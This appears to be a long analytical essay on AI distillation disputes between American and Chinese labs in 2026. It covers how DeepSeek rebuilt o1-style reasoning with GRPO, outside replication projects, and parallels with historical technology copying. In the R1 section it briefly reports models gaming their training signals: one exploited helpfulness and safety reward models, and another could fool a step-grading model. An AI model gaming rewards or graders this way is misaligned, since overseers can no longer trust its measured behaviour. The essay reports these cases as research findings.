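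Anthropic's figures then grew. In June it wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba of distilling its models through 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In a longer report in September, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July and 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.ai). The increase for Alibaba may reflect new traffic, or accounts that Anthropic had not yet found in June.

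Anthropic says it matched the accounts to each company through technical records, and that other firms confirmed some of the February cases. But the counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accused. It has also long supported the export controls that it says these campaigns undermine.

Distillation itself is legal and common, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

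### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests, and only the two companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed ahead.

Within days Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that he also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers. If so, the servers may explain some of the progress he attributed to distillation. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded".

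*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and told Chinese reporters that its gains came from new architecture and training methods. It also reports that Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI official who attacked Moonshot's decision to publish the weights, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His concession carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports complaints from other researchers that the American government had not produced evidence.

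There was some evidence in K3's answers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he sampled, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lee, Zhou and colleagues also used this clue in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, which proposes a way to score models for signs of distillation, including confusion about their own identity. In their tests, Alibaba's Qwen-Max said it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had made it.

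If a model mistakenly calls itself Claude, that suggests it was trained on text Claude wrote. The mistake does not show who collected the text, since many of Claude's answers are on the public internet, or how much the model gained from it.

In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim. Their report *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) states that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. But Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the document describing its abilities and risks, on 9 June, only five weeks before K3 came out. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks training on Fable's outputs therefore probably had no effect on K3. Both could be nearly right, because Moonshot may have collected many of Fable's answers in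 those weeks but must have finished most of K3's training before it could use them.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a similar problem with dates. They list GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 could have helped with later versions of the two models, but not with the R1 that caused alarm in January.

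### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

In its February account, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges but did not count tokens. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, or roughly three pages of English, the total would be 32 billion tokens. According to its technical report on V3, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain that model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

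| Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of V3's pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.2% |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.3% |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |

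The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Lambert guessed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which makes the February total 150 to 400 billion. His guess is reasonable for programming sessions, where a single request may include whole files. But much of that text would be repetition, because those sessions usually resend the earlier conversation with each request.

Even if Lambert's guess is right, the February exchanges contain only a small fraction of the text used to pretrain a large model. They matter more in post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. This takes far less text than pretraining. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, MiniMax alone would have collected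 more than that from Claude.

Developers can also choose fine-tuning examples to fill a particular gap. A model may learn a skill it barely had from 100,000 worked solutions to one kind of programming problem, whereas huge amounts of pretraining text add nothing new. Grades are even more compact, because a single number can indicate which of two long answers the student model should prefer.

By this standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were still very few. Lambert thought they were probably a small team's experiment and would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, although the accusation against it attracted the most attention in February.

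### What students have learned from their teachers

Early experiments had discouraging results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many groups trained small open models on its answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested these claims by training models of up to 13 billion parameters on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's text, up to 150 million tokens.

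Human raters often thought the imitators' answers were as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning, the imitators improved very little except at tasks their training examples had covered. They had learned to write fluent, confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. Starting from a larger model improved performance more than training on additional ChatGPT answers.

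Two years later the results looked quite different. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult questions, along with chains of reasoning that a Gemini model had generated for them. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the model answered 8 correctly before the fine-tuning and 15 after it.

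The teacher's text was more useful than in 2023 because it contained the reasoning as well as the answer. The student was also much stronger. Alibaba had trained Qwen on trillions of tokens, including much mathematics, so the 1,000 examples may mostly have taught it to use abilities it already had. The cost of those 26 minutes leaves out what Alibaba spent, just as the two-year schedule for the Tu-4 leaves out a decade of work on engines. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict the difference between the two experiments.

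DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 contains the most direct comparison. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought it to 47 per cent on the same kind of competition problems, while training on R1's reasoning brought it to 73 per cent. R1 itself, which is about twenty times larger, scored 80 per cent.

That result does not carry over easily to Kimi K3. The Qwen student was far smaller than its teacher, R1, and DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning because it owned the model. Moonshot was training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and could not openly read Claude's reasoning. Competition mathematics is also narrow and easy to check, unlike much of what people want from a frontier model.

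Copying from a stronger teacher can fail. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and says the projects behind the best open training recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers. A smaller model is often the better teacher, for reasons nobody fully understands. If so, a company cannot expect to match the best model just by buying access to it.

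Testing the 2026 accusations would mean training K3 or Qwen again without any American outputs and comparing the two versions. Only the companies that built them could do that, and it would be very expensive. In its February account, Anthropic measured the traffic but not how much any model improved. Even Just Security, which argues for sanctions, accepts that the gain from such a campaign is hard to measure from outside.

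### Is distillation the core of Chinese progress?

The three American agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The size of the campaigns shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models, since a company with plenty of cheap access may collect far more than it uses.

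Others who take the threat seriously are more cautious about how much distillation contributes. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want Washington to restrict exports to the companies responsible, but they call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed" and say that Chinese developers make genuine advances. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Its summary calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, but its conclusion says the role "is not decisive".

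The best argument for treating distillation as a supplement comes from how developers now train their strongest models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which needs the student's own attempts. Another model's answers are of little use there because training has to correct the mistakes the student actually makes. Distilled examples help a model get started on a type of problem it cannot yet solve at all, but even that help is optional, since DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model without them.

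Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the writer has a reason to play down the practice. But anyone can check the argument against DeepSeek's paper. A better objection is that a teacher model can help with reinforcement learning without supplying answers, by writing new tasks or grading the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert replies that the samples were few, that grading by another model is unreliable and that the best models cost too much to use this way at scale.

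American models may also have helped Chinese companies by doing ordinary work. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build its training software and research new model designs, and the American agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check code. This is not distillation, because it doesn't require training on Claude's outputs. Its benefits may last longer than those of distillation if it speeds up the engineers instead of only improving one model.

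Distillation probably matters most to companies with less money and data. American developers pay experts to write out solutions. The writer at Zyphra thinks Chinese companies could do the same but use models instead because models are much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would set Chinese laboratories back temporarily, and that the independent ones would suffer most because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

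By November there were signs of such a setback. A Reuters report in the Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, quotes unnamed people who said that better safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the independent laboratory Zhipu, and had slowed work at Moonshot, another independent laboratory. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

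This is better evidence of dependence than any count of exchanges, since it concerns what happened when the supply shrank. It suggests a delay of months, though access to chips also affects the timing. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and threatened further delays. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, and so the smaller releases between flagship models. The limits on computing affect the huge pretraining runs that flagship models need.

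Companies can also train on the outputs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and use with access to their full probabilities. Some of the best of these models are Chinese. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, and then began fine-tuning it with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Few people would say Moonshot built Inkling. By the same reasoning, a Chinese model that began its fine-tuning with Claude's text still owes most of its ability to its own developers, provided they did the pretraining and reinforcement learning themselves.

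Distillation does let a follower respond to a new product much faster than the Soviet bloc responded to IBM's. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But MiniMax could collect examples of a new skill only after Anthropic had released a model with that skill. A student model needs training of its own to get ahead of its teacher. Lambert notes that this has happened inside Anthropic, where a version of the smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, which he believes it learned from.

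## Rebuilding a demonstrated AI capability: reasoning models after o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. After 130 days, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming contests.

American officials attributed R1 largely to distillation. But DeepSeek had described a method that other people could try, and many did. R1 is therefore the best-documented case of one AI company rebuilding a capability that another had only demonstrated.

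### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), concentrated on results. It reported that o1 beat 89 per cent of competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and did better than people with doctorates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's only explanation of the training was that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to make good use of its chain of thought, or written reasoning.

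OpenAI added that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. This was probably the most useful sentence for a rival, because it meant that spending more on the approach improved the results. The general idea was already public. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison compared o1 to the trick, known since 2022, of telling a model to think step by step.

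OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought but showed its customers only summaries, and it admitted that this was partly for competitive reasons. Rivals knew that the goal was reachable, as other governments knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. They did not know how OpenAI scored the reasoning during training, how good a model it had started with or what questions it had used.

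### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had devised in early 2024 for a mathematics model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research teams moved from one idea to the next, traces R1 to a problem with DeepSeek's earlier work, which had relied on worked examples that were slow to collect.

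*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, a model trained without such examples. DeepSeek took the base version of its V3 model, which had been through pretraining only, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. The model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the right format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

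In GRPO the model answers each question 16 times. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, ignoring the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

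A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can help. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, only 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer. R1-Zero began with a success rate of 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At that rate, 93 per cent of groups would contain a right answer.

After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent. Its answers had grown much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek asked annotators to rewrite some of it in a more natural style and used V3 to rewrite more in the same way. It then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples and started reinforcement learning again.

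The resulting model wrote about 600,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, then returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole collection, in effect distilling its own model. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning. It included rewards from models that judged helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model learned to exploit them.

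| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Base model fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1, after the last round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its mathematics score by 19 points, and DeepSeek needed two more stages to recover the loss.

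### What DeepSeek had to find out

DeepSeek also tried more elaborate methods than rewarding only the final answer. One was to grade every step of the reasoning, which OpenAI researchers had recommended in a 2023 paper. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained could fool a model that did the grading. It also tried the kind of tree search that helped Google DeepMind's AlphaGo win at Go, but a model choosing its next word has far more options than a Go player choosing a move. DeepSeek gave up both methods, though it said others might make them work.

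Its first models were also too weak. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method started to work at 32 billion parameters. The arithmetic above may partly explain this, since a weak model rarely produces a correct answer to learn from.

Some of the lessons were the values of individual training settings. GRPO limits how much credit the model gets in one update for making a piece of text more likely. The usual limit in this family of algorithms is 1.2 times the previous probability, but DeepSeek raised it to 11 times for R1 and found that the setting mattered a lot. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and the model's scores rose sharply.

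A company may spend a lot of computing power finding such numbers, but once it publishes them, a rival can type them in. Jet engines are different, because knowing the right width for a cooling hole does not mean a factory can drill it.

It is unclear how long this work took. As *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out, DeepSeek does not say whether the failed attempts came before or after R1-Zero. Some of the work may be older than o1. DeepSeek describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba released in August 2024, but its wording leaves unclear whether the experiment preceded o1 or only the model did. If the experiment did, DeepSeek was already pursuing the same approach, and o1 mainly gave it a reason to move faster.

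### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 at first. A longer version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, put it at $294,000. This covers 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the fine-tuning data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000.

The $294,000 figure leaves out the V3 base model, which DeepSeek said had cost $5.5 million, or 19 times as much. Ball (2025) pointed out in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that even the $5.5 million does not include buying the chips, building a data centre or hiring staff. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, its failed attempts, and the wages of its annotators and of the 18 people it lists as core contributors.

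According to the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), nobody could independently confirm DeepSeek's claim to have used 2,048 H800 chips, though the company's methods could have produced the efficiency it reported on them.

The $294,000 is therefore roughly what a second attempt would cost someone who already had V3 and knew exactly what to do. The final runs took about 280 hours, less than 12 of the 130 days. Since DeepSeek has published V3's weights, another company could start from the same place. Nobody can calculate the kind of imitation cost Mansfield measured, because OpenAI has never said what it spent on o1.

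### How close R1 came to o1

The table shows DeepSeek's comparison of V3, R1 and the 17 December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
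| GPQA, hard science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in contests, where a program can check thousands of answers quickly. It was clearly behind in editing code and in factual knowledge. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on real software tasks because their tests take so long to run. The gap on factual questions probably comes from pretraining, since practising mathematics does not teach a model facts it has never seen.

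V3 may also have learned something from OpenAI. DeepSeek concedes that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately. The Virginia researchers thought it likely that DeepSeek had used distillation and unlikely that it had stolen a model's weights. DeepSeek's best evidence that its method does not depend on copying o1 is its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before anyone outside OpenAI could have copied o1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version. The method evidently works without a reasoning model as teacher, but the result was far below the roughly 80 per cent that R1 scored on the same test.

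### How far outsiders got with the paper

DeepSeek published R1's weights and an outline of its method, but not the training data or, at first, most of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the teams that tried to fill the gaps. Many of them tried to reproduce the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which was easier than reproducing R1 itself. They collected questions, had R1 answer them, kept the answers that passed a check and fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the result.

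| Project | Examples | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 32 billion | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 32 billion | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 32 billion | 57.1% |

Two teams matched DeepSeek's distilled model within a few months, one of them with a tenth of the data. Developers learned by experiment which examples were useful for training. Light-R1 kept only problems that a small model usually got wrong. The AI company Hugging Face collected 220,000 problems for its Open-R1 project but got better results from a selection of 94,000, perhaps because the others were too easy. Bespoke Labs found that its automatic checker was rejecting three-quarters of R1's answers. When it used another model to judge them instead, it kept 73 per cent.

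Some of the test scores are less reliable than they look. Only Light-R1 and LIMO reported removing the test questions from their data, and Light-R1 found that questions from MATH-500, another popular test, had leaked into several of the datasets. On the newer 2025 AIME, Light-R1 scored 64.3 per cent and LIMO 44.5 per cent, though those problems may simply have been harder.

These projects could freely train on R1's outputs, so they are weak evidence of whether the paper alone was enough. The attempts to repeat the reinforcement learning are better evidence. A Berkeley project, TinyZero, tried it at low cost, and researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried it on small models. In April 2025 the best model of about 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 43.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances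 LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size had scored 55.5 per cent, and R1-Zero 77.9 per cent.

Outsiders could therefore make the method work on their own models, including ones as small as those DeepSeek had given up on. But these projects did not run it on a model of R1's size. DeepSeek had used 512 H800 chips at once, which few universities could afford. Larger companies were already developing reasoning models. Alibaba had released its own open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, and it scored 50 per cent on the same test.

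By June 2026 the recipe was in textbooks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the de facto reference for training reasoning models, but also describes R1 as "fully open-source", which it is not. In its longer paper, DeepSeek promises to release the training data, but "xxx" appears where the web address should be. The guide also warns that reinforcement learning is unstable without a first stage of readable examples, although R1-Zero was trained without one.

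### How long is the lag?

R1's lag of about four months was fairly typical. The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one index and measures how long after a model first reaches a given score an open-weight model does the same. It put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and about four months in 2026.

How long DeepSeek took to catch up with OpenAI depends on which dates one compares. R1 came out 130 days after the preview of o1 but only 34 days after the date on the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. By then OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. Release dates can also make rivals look closer than they are, because the leader may spend months testing a finished model before releasing it.

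Companies whose models score equally may also differ in what they can do with those models. Ball argued that export controls on chips were never likely to stop a Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark, and that the benefits of AI come from running a model for millions of people, which takes far more chips. By that measure, DeepSeek was more than 130 days behind.

Other errors make followers look slower than they are. An index of open-weight models omits any model a follower keeps private, and a company that publishes its weights may delay releasing its best work. A follower may also have started before the leader announced anything, as DeepSeek perhaps did. For the best models, though, the benchmark lag probably understates the leader's advantage. R1's weakest results were on factual knowledge and everyday programming, which most users need more than competition mathematics.

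Developers who wait need less computing power to copy a capability. In 2024 Epoch researchers studied more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate a follower four months behind needs about 71 per cent of the leader's computing power, and a follower two years behind needs 12.5 per cent. The researchers measured how well models predicted ordinary text, so the rate may be different for reinforcement learning. The 29 per cent reduction from a four-month wait is too small to explain how quickly R1 appeared. DeepSeek gained more from having a strong base model ready and knowing what to aim for.

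Ball concluded from R1 that OpenAI's breakthrough had been fairly simple, although many observers had assumed in September 2024 that the company was years ahead. He also thought that governments can restrict chips but cannot stop good researchers from making the same discovery. R1 supports his view of o1, but the next breakthrough may not be as simple, and the leading developer may disclose even less about it than OpenAI did about o1.

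### How much do research papers leave out?

Two studies from 2026 tested this by having AI agents rebuild published results. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the details missing from papers into types borrowed from Collins's work on tacit knowledge. Some are missing because authors assume readers know earlier work, some emerge only when a person runs the code, and some are habits that a whole field shares.

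Their system, PaperRepro, tries to recover each of them. It finds the most relevant papers that the target paper cites and decides what code it can reuse from them, what it must adapt and what it must write. It then runs the program and uses the errors and scores to repair it. Finally, it reproduces groups of similar papers and looks for practices they have in common. On 40 test papers, its results differed from those of the official code by 10.04 per cent on average. Li and colleagues call this an improvement of 24.68 per cent over the best rival system, which implies that system's gap was about 13.3 per cent.

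The knowledge that PaperRepro recovered was tacit only in a loose sense. Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent cannot settle from the paper alone but can settle with other papers, their code and the results of test runs. This definition excludes anything the agent could never recover, so the study cannot show how much knowledge of that kind exists. Collins's laser builders had to visit one another, but PaperRepro only had to read other people's code. AI research leaves an unusually full written record, which helps anyone trying to copy it, but only while related work stays public.

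Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, asked whether an agent can get better at replication with practice. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper and gave an agent 60 minutes, internet access and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip to rerun the experiment and redraw the figure. Many of the experiments were too big for these limits, so the agent had to devise a smaller one that still tested the same claim. The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 papers and used 242 for training.

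Their agent, Faraday, is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that hands the programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. They trained it with a version of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had published. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks and on 60 per cent of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. On the scientific tasks, its average score was 6 per cent higher than Claude's and 8 per cent higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone.

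GPT-5.5 also wrote the code for Faraday, so the gain over GPT-5.5 alone presumably came from better decisions about what to build and test. The weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed would have called that judgement and thought it took years to acquire, but here a small model learned some of it from 242 exercises.

The margins are modest, however, and another copy of GPT-5.5 assigned the scores. Falck and colleagues checked its scores against 117 rankings by 20 researchers, who also preferred Faraday where the model had scored it higher. The papers were well known, so the models may have remembered some of the results from training. Faraday also had a paper with only one figure missing, whereas DeepSeek had little more than OpenAI's announcement.

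## Which conditions made copying cheap or costly, and which hold for AI

DeepSeek matched o1's contest scores in about four months, while Chinese firms have worked on lithography machines since at least 2002. The table compares the seven cases on five questions. Gilli and Gilli studied Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters as a pair, but each has its own row here.

| Case | What the copier held | Could it see the method? | What was missing | How fast the original moved on | Could the copier design a successor? |
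|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | Three flyable B-29s and manuals | Mostly, but not for metals or rubber | Suppliers for many parts | Slowly | Yes |
| Soviet-bloc mainframes | IBM's manuals and software | The programming rules, but not the chipmaking | Good chips and disks | A new range every few years | Rarely |
| Nuclear weapons | Documents (Soviet Union), veterans (Britain) | No bomb to examine | Fissile material | Slowly enough for a simple bomb to stay useful | Yes |
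| German battleships | Reports and a British rangefinder | Partly | Experience in warships | Steadily | Yes |
| Chinese stealth fighters | Stolen files and a downed F-117 | The shape, but not the engines or software | Engine makers | Hardly at all after 2011 | Apparently |
| Chinese EUV lithography | Parts and former ASML staff | Very little | Mirrors and service engineers | Steadily | Too early to say |
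| Training on a rival's outputs | Answers from a working model | The skills, but not the training | Compute and hidden reasoning | A new model every few months | Disputed |
| Reasoning models after o1 | OpenAI's results and a few examples | The general approach only | Little | A stronger model within months | Yes, but still behind |

No single condition separates the quick copies from the slow ones. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb in four years without examining one, while China took about as long as the Americans to develop a stealth fighter despite having terabytes of stolen files.

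### What the product gives away

The Tu-4 is the best evidence that a product is cheap to copy when engineers can work out how it was made by examining it. Soviet engineers could trace even a gun-control circuit by hand. Finished turbine blades and EUV mirrors don't reveal how the factory made them, and copiers made slow progress even when they had samples to examine.

The Soviet atomic bomb and DeepSeek's R1 are evidence against this condition, because neither the Soviet Union nor DeepSeek had the original to take apart. Both knew the goal was reachable and already had people who could work towards it by experiment.

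A frontier model's answers reveal little about how it was trained, but another model can learn skills directly from them. People who copied earlier technologies could not use the product itself to train a replacement.

Estimates of what distillation is worth to Chinese companies are rough. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks the gap with American models could almost double without it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. But that estimate counts every benefit of following. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, read their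 blog posts, and buy the same training tasks more cheaply. If losing all these benefits would only double the gap, losing distillation alone must matter less than Khan thinks.

Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a better test. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic claims that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but says the effect may not last. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. New limits on overseas computing arrived at almost the same time as the countermeasures, so it will be hard to tell which of them caused a delay.

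### Skills the follower already had

Most of the quick copiers had done related work for years. Soviet engine designers had learned from Wright, Germany had Krupp's steel, and DeepSeek had the V3 base model. Libya, by contrast, had few engineers who could use what it bought. But skills were not always enough. Nikon and Canon knew lithography as well as almost anyone and never sold an EUV machine.

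Chinese AI companies are in a strong position here. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a similar figure for researchers who took their first degree in China, and adds that more of them now stay there to work. Neither figure shows how many work in China, because many Chinese graduates have joined American companies. A Stanford analysis, described in an article reposted on the forum SemiWiki, gives more direct evidence. It found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek therefore seems to have relied less on training abroad than South Africa's nuclear programme did.

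Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent and did not fully explain Chinese progress. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have built models close to America's only because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Both count talent as a cause, so they disagree mainly about how much of the progress it explains. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which gives it a reason to stress the loopholes and distillation.

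AI skills also seem to transfer more easily than jet engine skills. Laboratories in both countries train similar kinds of models with much the same software and published techniques. In this respect AI looks more like manufacturing in 1906, when a firm could apply skills from one industry in another, than like the aerospace industry the Gillis described.

### Hiring people when laboratories publish less

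Former ASML engineers helped China build an EUV light source, and Gene Amdahl took what he had learned at IBM to his own firm. But Britain's Los Alamos veterans could not make up for a shortage of money, and most countries that built a nuclear bomb never recruited foreign designers for significant parts of the work.

Researchers often move between American AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. California, where both companies have their headquarters, has long refused to enforce most contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor, though trade-secret law still applies. Researchers who return to China also take some knowledge with them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts these researchers and espionage together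 as one of the ways Chinese companies draw on American work.

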